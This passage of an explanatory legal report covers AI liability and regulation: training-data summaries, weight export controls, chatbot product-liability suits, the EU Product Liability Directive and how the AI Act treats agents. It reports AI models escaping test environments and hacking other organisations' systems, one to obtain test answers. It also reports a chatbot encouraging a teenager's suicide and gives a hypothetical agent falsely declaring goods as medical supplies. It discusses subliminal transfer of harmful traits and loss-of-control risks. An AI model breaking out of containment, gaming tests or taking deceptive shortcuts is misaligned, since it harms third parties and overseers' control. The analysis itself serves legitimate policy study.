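Everalbum knew whose photos it had used, but outsiders usually cannot find out what a model was trained on. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act tries to change this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. It also applies to models whose weights anyone can download.

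The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The provider gives the approximate amount of text, images and other material, and names the main public datasets. It states whether it used licensed data, data from its own users or material generated by other AI models. For websites, it lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. It also describes how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

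A large newspaper can probably use such a list to check whether a developer copied its site, but a novelist whose book appeared on a small website may learn nothing, because the summary does not list individual works. The Act's preamble allows this lack of detail, partly to protect trade secrets. A summary can therefore help decide whom to question, but a court or regulator would usually need the underlying records to establish what happened to a particular work.

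### Export control of weights

Export law regulates who can obtain the file. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that mostly concerned advanced chips but also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, unless the developer had published them. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allies. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

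The rule would have made theft and transfer harder, since licences came with security conditions. But it controlled the movement of the weights, and a foreign customer could still have used a model over the internet while the file stayed in an American data centre.

The department used its export powers very differently on 12 June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order issued that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that one now exists in practice. Export law let the government quickly cut off users' access to a service, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to restore that access because it contains no standard for how an AI system should behave.

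### What the contents of the file leave out

Rules that treat a model as data are well suited to questions about where it came from and who holds it. They let regulators trace training data, restrict who can have the weights and sometimes order the weights destroyed. Control over the weights also matters when a model acts as an agent, because its developer cannot switch off a stolen copy.

Overseeing a running agent also requires control over its actions. When the shop's assistant orders 200 kettles, nobody moves or copies the weights in a way that would concern a privacy or export regulator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes access control, which limits the information a system can reach, from action control, which limits what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. Action control has to operate when the system acts. A rule about stored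 data could keep the assistant from accessing customers' addresses, but it would not stop the assistant from ordering from an uncertified supplier.

Treating a model as data also helps only some of the people it might harm. These rules may give a claim to someone whose photos or health records went into the weights, but they give none to the customer whose kitchen burned down, whether or not the developer obtained its training data lawfully.

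A model can do things that no auditor could find by searching its contents. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab and colleagues had language models infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit users' comments. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one illustration, a writer complains of waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model infers the city. It needs no stored record of the writer to do this, so deleting such records would not prevent it.

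Checking the training data can also miss problems. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the original model, trained on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. The same thing happened with harmful tendencies, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations. The effect generally appeared only when both models had the same starting point, but developers often train models on the output of closely related ones. A training summary would list the numbers as AI-generated data, and a reader who inspected them would find nothing wrong.

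Some researchers hope to identify a model's tendencies by studying how its weights work, which would be a much better audit than a search for stored text. But an agent's actions also depend on its instructions and tools. The model file would be the same whether a shop's AI assistant could only recommend a kettle or could buy 200 of them. To learn what the assistant would do in the shop, an auditor would have to run it there, or in a realistic copy, with its tools connected.

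## Is an AI system a product, a service or speech?

People who say an AI system injured them usually sue the companies behind it, and courts then treat the system as a tool. In the United States, the result may depend on whether a judge classifies the system as a product, a service or speech. If it is a product, the company can be strictly liable, even if its engineers were careful. If it is a service, the injured person usually has to prove carelessness. A court in Hangzhou, China, has taken this approach to a chatbot. If the harm came from speech, the First Amendment may protect the company from both kinds of claim. A chatbot could plausibly fit any of these categories, because a company designs it, runs it for customers and sells access to the text it produces.

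### Why courts did not treat words as products

American product liability law developed around physical goods. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, defines a product in section 19 as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, but services do not.

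Information in a book does not count as a product either. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) recounts the case of two foragers who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and became so ill they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The federal appeals court held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. Tone gives the example of a book whose binding explodes, in which case the reader could bring a product claim. Courts applied similar reasoning to the game Dungeons & Dragons and to violent video games.

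The court in the mushroom case accepted earlier decisions that aeronautical charts are products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. But courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

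### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and asked the chatbot what it would think if he came home to it right then. Its reply encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

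Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. Her ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) does not establish that Garcia's allegations are true, because a judge at that stage has to assume they are.

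The companies argued that the app was a service. Conway looked to an earlier Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim was about a defect in the app, not about ideas expressed in it. Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. She objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide, but also to the lack of age checks, reporting tools and a way to exclude indecent content, and to characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, and reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

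The companies also argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The companies had compared their chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. Conway drew instead on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. The same doubt may apply to a chatbot's words. Conway did not decide the question, so the ruling does not mean that AI output lacks First Amendment protection.

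Google remained in the case too. Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied the computing power the app needed. Conway held that Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component if this was true. Companies that supply models for others to build on could face the same argument.

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence. The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The best-known American ruling that treats a chatbot app as a product is therefore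 a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it.

### The suits that followed

By August 2026, one tracker listed nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to Tone. Many of them concern ChatGPT. In February a California judge grouped some of these in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the group has twelve cases and that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing out a "sycophantic" chatbot that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Despite its title, the order only coordinates the cases and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

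Other rulings have left open whether an AI system is a product, a service or speech. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while a similar case went through the state courts. The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May and to give his chat logs to the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

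A lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raises the speech question again. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss it, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

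A social media case suggests that plaintiffs can win without a court classifying software as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed a young user. The court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, so the plaintiff won on negligence. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* says the court's First Amendment analysis distinguished liability for content from liability for design. This distinction is close to the one Conway drew, and it may matter more to chatbot makers than whether a court calls their software a product.

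### The objections of free-speech lawyers

The legal scholar Eric Goldman rejects that line. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also thinks Conway was plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech, and that the proper question was who was speaking.

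The free-speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis "cursory" and urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Two digital rights groups, CDT and EFF, also supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases free-speech protection on the public's right to receive ideas whatever their source and on a company's right to editorial control. Barthold extends the right to editorial control to a developer's choice of training data, objectives and guardrails.

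Tone, who writes for FIRE, is more concerned with the consequences of liability. Tone argues that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper, cannot check every sentence before it is published, so broad liability might lead developers to block whole subjects, including useful ones such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom. Tone adds that readers can reject an idea, whereas a driver can do little about a faulty accelerator.

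Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's words are speech, at least for the person reading them. But courts hold people liable for some speech, such as fraud, so this would not end every lawsuit. The objection to separating design from content is stronger for some features than for others. A company can add an age check without changing anything the chatbot tells adults. Goldman argued that the government could not require such checks, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. But a chatbot's stutter consists of words, even though Conway counted it as design. The sycophancy alleged in the ChatGPT cases is even harder to classify, because it results from how the developer trained the model but appears only in what the chatbot says.

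Tone's comparison with a reader also fits someone consulting a mushroom guide better than it fits a 14-year-old who has talked to the same chatbot character for months. Tone accepts that a chatbot coaching one person through a harmful act raises harder questions than general information does.

### How a court decides that a design is defective

Under strict liability, a plaintiff must still show that the product was defective, and American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the ChatGPT cases, argue that the chatbot is defective under this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

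The risk-utility test compares the product with a safer version that the company could have made. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and causes serious harm to one in a million of them. A $2 million safeguard would reduce that to one in 5 million. If each case of harm costs $5 million, the comparison looks like this:

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases of serious harm | 10 | 2 |
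| Cost of the harm | $50 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $2 million |
| Total | $50 million | $12 million |

The safeguard costs $2 million and prevents eight cases worth $40 million in total. A company that left it out would have trouble defending the design. It could reply that the safeguard also blocks harmless conversations, but the loss from blocking them would have to exceed $38 million, or $3.80 per user, to change the result.

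Real cases are harder because nobody supplies the rates. If the company tried the chatbot on a million people without the safeguard, it would expect one case of serious harm but would have about a 37% chance of seeing none. A small trial therefore could not show whether the safeguard worked. The plaintiff would need the company's test results and conversation logs, and perhaps an expert to explain them.

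If the company installs the safeguard, two people still suffer serious harm, and they would probably lose under this test unless they could identify another improvement worth its cost. Strict liability in design cases is therefore closer to negligence than its name suggests. The main difference is that the court judges the design rather than how carefully the designers worked.

A well-designed product can still be defective if it lacks an adequate warning about a foreseeable risk. The plaintiff has to show that the missing warning caused the injury, so a claim can fail if the person ignored warnings or already knew of the danger. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its risks. The defence objected that she had not said she usually monitored his technology or read warnings, but Conway knew of no rule that required her to say so.

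Warnings are less useful when software acts by itself. The company that sold the kitchenware shop its purchasing assistant could have warned the owner to check suppliers' safety certificates, but the customer whose kitchen burned down would never have seen that warning.

### The EU makes software a product

EU legislation has settled much of the argument over how to classify AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. The developer counts as a manufacturer and is strictly liable for defects. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

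The preamble says that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice would raise a new question, because a court could regard the advice as information or as a failure of the software that produced it.

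Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety, and how long the product stayed under the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but the Directive removes that defence for defects in software they still control and for failures to supply an update needed for safety. A vendor that runs a purchasing assistant on its own servers would therefore remain responsible for the software long after a shop signed up.

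The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets more help than before. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
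- the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. One example of such difficulty in the preamble is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

These rules would help in the Law Commission's example of a household robot that inexplicably injures an infant, because a court could presume from such an obvious malfunction that the robot was defective.

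The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property or data used only for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. If an assistant wasted €50,000 of a French shop's money on kettles, the shop would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on another law.

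In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It could have helped people whose losses product law does not cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so proof in such cases still depends largely on national law.

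### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would also settle the product question by statute, by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. Developers could be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. The shop would therefore face little risk of liability under the bill if it used its assistant as supplied.

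Under the bill, individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General would have four years to sue. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which could raise concerns about fairness and due process, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it passed, companies could raise the First Amendment, because Congress cannot remove constitutional protection by calling speech a product.

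### When the system works as designed

Product law has most difficulty with software that finds a harmful way to do what its user asked. Suppose the shop's AI assistant has to get a delivery before the weekend. It finds that a courier gives priority to medical supplies, so it declares the kettles as medical supplies. As a result, a patient's medicine misses the van, and the patient ends up in hospital. The software ran without errors, and nobody at the vendor had anticipated that it would do this.

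A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the assistant has none because every customer's copy works the same way. A claim under the consumer expectations test is possible but uncertain, since people may not yet have settled expectations of such software. Under the risk-utility test, the patient could propose a safer design that requires human approval before the assistant makes declarations to other companies.

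The vendor would reply that the risk was unforeseeable. Whether it was depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Hardly anyone would have predicted kettles labelled as medical supplies, but developers know that AI agents sometimes take improper shortcuts to reach a goal. American courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant could have predicted exactly how it would happen. The patient therefore has a reasonable case that the design was defective, if the approval step was practical and would have prevented the injury.

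The Directive's preamble is more favourable to the patient. It states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the Directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict it. A vendor would have trouble using this defence for a well-known tendency to take shortcuts, but might succeed if no researcher had ever observed that kind of behaviour.

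Some harmful acts involve no defect. If the assistant bought kettles from a seller whose forged safety certificate would have fooled an expert, there might be no safer design to compare the assistant with. Making the assistant's vendor pay anyway would turn product liability into general insurance.

Product law may also not apply if nobody has put the system on the market. Tone describes an incident in which an OpenAI model, during an internal test with reduced safeguards, escaped its test environment and broke into other organisations' systems to find the answers to the test. According to Tone, existing tort law can deal with such tangible harm. But the Directive exempts a manufacturer that has neither put the product on the market nor brought it into service, so the owner of a breached system would probably need a different legal claim, even if the test was defective.

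## How does the EU AI Act classify models and agents?

The Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an AI system injures someone. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies whether or not anyone gets hurt. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the Act as regulating AI "through a product-safety lens". Its drafters modelled it on EU safety law for goods such as lifts and toys, under which a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements, documents the result and attaches a CE mark before selling it.

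The Act's definition of an AI system refers to autonomy, objectives and effects on the outside world, which is close to what computer scientists mean by an agent. The Act therefore partly describes AI systems as agents, but it treats them as tools and places all its duties on people and organisations.

### What counts as an AI system

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official page of the Act's definitions, begins with the definition of an AI system. The kitchenware shop's purchasing assistant meets each part of it:

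| Words of Article 3(1) | What they require | The shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based" | It runs on computers | It runs in a data centre |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from people | It orders stock without asking |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because of the word "may" | Its weights stay fixed, which does not matter |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | A goal that someone states, or one implied by its design or training | Keep the business stocked until January |
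| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | It does more than follow rules that people wrote | The model works out which supplier to try |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Its outputs can affect something else | 200 kettles arrive |

Under the Act, AI differs from ordinary software mainly in its ability to infer. The autonomy requirement is easy to meet, because Recital 12 of the Act's preamble requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". An email spam filter and an agent that works alone for a week both meet it. Greater autonomy does not by itself move a system into a stricter class.

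The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### A separate track for models

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model alone is not an AI system under the Act. The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models separately, and an AI agent usually involves both.

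A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Because "wide range" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model probably qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ computational operations. A model that only plays chess does not qualify, however much computing power its training used.

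Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers have heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

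A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Training a model with one billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just enough for the general-purpose category. Training one with 100 billion weights on the same number of tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just enough for the presumption of systemic risk.

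The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't measure how the model behaves. The provider of a model above the compute threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk. The criteria for designation, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. A highly autonomous model could therefore face the heavier duties even if it took little compute to train.

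### Where a general office agent falls

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or deciding who gets credit. For most other systems, the Act requires little beyond transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

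When the Act classifies an AI system by purpose, it uses the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. This works well for software that marks exams, but less well for an agent that can do almost any office job.

Suppose a shop in France licenses an office agent whose instructions say it handles email, scheduling and orders. None of these is in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the agent is not high-risk, even if it has full access to the shop's bank account. In November the owner asks it to read 60 applications for a Christmas job and choose five people to interview. The same software is now doing a high-risk task, because Annex III covers systems intended for filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

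Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The shop owner might then have to produce technical documentation for software that only the vendor can inspect. The vendor would have to help unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

The rule is harder to apply if nobody deliberately chose the new purpose. The owner might tell the agent to sort out staffing for December, and the agent might respond by ranking the applicants. A regulator could say that the vague instruction changed the intended purpose, or that a vendor who advertises an agent for "any office task" intended it for recruitment all along. The second reading would make many general agents high-risk, but vendors could avoid that by excluding recruitment in their instructions for use. But the agent could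 still rank applicants unless the vendor also blocked it from doing so.

The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include uses that the provider did not intend and that result from human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems. This concept affects how the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, but not whether the system is classified as high-risk.

The duties on models partly fill this gap, because they apply whatever a customer does with the agent. If the agent's model is above the systemic-risk threshold, the model's developer must assess dangerous capabilities even though the vendor sells a scheduling tool. But this duty covers large-scale risks to the EU, so it doesn't extend to one shop choosing its Christmas staff unfairly.

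### Duties for high-risk systems

If the office agent is high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system and reduce those risks. For an agent that screens applicants, this process should include checking whether the agent treats similar candidates differently.

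Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. A rejected applicant who complained in May about a decision made in November could find the records had just been deleted. The Act also requires the logs to support monitoring and help identify risks, but it does not say how much of an agent's work they must capture. A record of every search and tool call would be much more useful than a list of final decisions.

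Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- stop it safely.

Oversight must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so an agent that works alone needs stronger measures than a program that only makes suggestions. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

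Article 14's human oversight rules fit a system that recommends one decision at a time. The owner can reject a list of five candidates, but if the agent has already emailed rejections to the other 55, it is too late to press a stop button, and reversing the decision may not repair the damage. A provider could meet the oversight duty by making the agent wait for approval before it contacts anyone, but Article 14 does not list the actions that need approval.

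Providers must also report serious incidents. Article 73 generally gives them up to 15 days after they learn of one. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that broke into a company's computers but only looked around might not cause any of these.

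### Loss of control

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

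The Code names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also consider capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to such risks, including long-term planning, evading human oversight and resisting changes to goals. The list also includes the ability to automate AI research, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

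One item on the list, "lawlessness", is especially close to the agent framing. The Code defines it as a tendency to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The model's conduct is thus judged by a standard made for people, although the developer is responsible for the result. A developer would therefore have a reason to test, for example, whether its model falsely declares kettles as medical supplies to get them delivered faster.

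According to Pistillo, signatories to the Code commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the Commission can challenge its assessment. The Code also fills part of the gap in incident reporting, because signatories have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights elsewhere.

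### Is there a gap for agents?

The Act's main text was settled before AI agents became common products, and it has no separate category for them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 academic articles, found no dedicated EU framework for agents and identified only one formal framework anywhere, which Singapore issued in January 2026. The review did not search everything the Commission has published. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines also use the categories of AI system and general-purpose model, so a company has to work out for itself how the two sets of rules combine in an agent.

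The Commission replies that the existing rules are enough. A spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission also told Soares that providers of advanced models must deal with potential loss of control from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

The Act applies to agents, because an agent almost certainly contains a model and forms part of an AI system. The stricter duties for systems depend on a purpose that someone wrote down in advance, while those for models usually depend on the amount of training. This leaves a gap, because neither trigger depends directly on what an agent has permission to do, such as spend money or send emails.

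The Act is product legislation, so it relies on concepts such as "placing on the market". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to an unreleased model that has affected real systems. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the powers exist but that the enforcers need more staff, expertise and political support.

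### Which rules apply now

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The change came in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a companion to the proposed changes to privacy law that has already taken effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the two groups of high-risk systems:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
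| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The French shop's vendor therefore does not yet have to provide the logs or oversight features described in Articles 12 and 14. For now, the Act mostly constrains agents through the companies that develop their models.

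The Commission alone enforces the rules on those companies, through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A recall may be less effective than it seems. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem. Cutting off access would restrict what an agent can do, whichever model it runs on.

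### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in general terms that the AI Office's first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and monitoring.

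Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

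Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents because they happened during tests. This argument depends on two exclusions in Article 2. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of both.

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose ...". Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development activity involving AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

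### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

Article 2(6) is probably too narrow to protect most tests by commercial developers. Pistillo stresses the words "specifically" and "sole" and notes that the Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. A company that tests a model it plans to sell has more than a scientific purpose.

OpenAI may have a better argument about one of its models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role in its break-in at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Article 2(6) might apply if OpenAI built that model only to study AI, but the research would look product-oriented if OpenAI used the model to help develop commercial products.

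Article 2(8) gives the lawyers a stronger argument because it expressly mentions testing. It stops applying once a model is on the market, so a company could not use it to exclude a new test of a model that it already sold in the EU.

The European Commission's statements about unreleased models seem at first to conflict. *Scope and objectives*, a question-and-answer page from the Commission, says that the Act does not apply to research and development before release. But the Commission also says that a provider's duties cover a model's whole life, which, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, begins with "the large pre-training run".

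One way to reconcile them is to have the duties start only when a company releases a model, but require the company to account for the model's earlier development too. That would give the Commission power over a test of a model that later went on sale, but not obviously over a model that stayed in the laboratory.

A model can also fall under the Act without a public release. The preamble says a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Pistillo therefore argues that the Act can cover models a company uses only internally. But the definition requires use in the EU, so the Commission might have to show, for example, that staff in a European office used the system. Pistillo favours a broad reading but still concludes that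 the Act probably doesn't cover testing before internal deployment.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay contained, but the agents reached real computers. To apply the exception for real-world testing, the Commission would have to argue that a test can become a real-world test by accident, which stretches the definition.

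That reading is awkward because a company that planned a field trial would face stricter rules than one that lost control of a laboratory test. Gori raises a similar concern about the Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether a developer should be able to rely on not having wanted an incident, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

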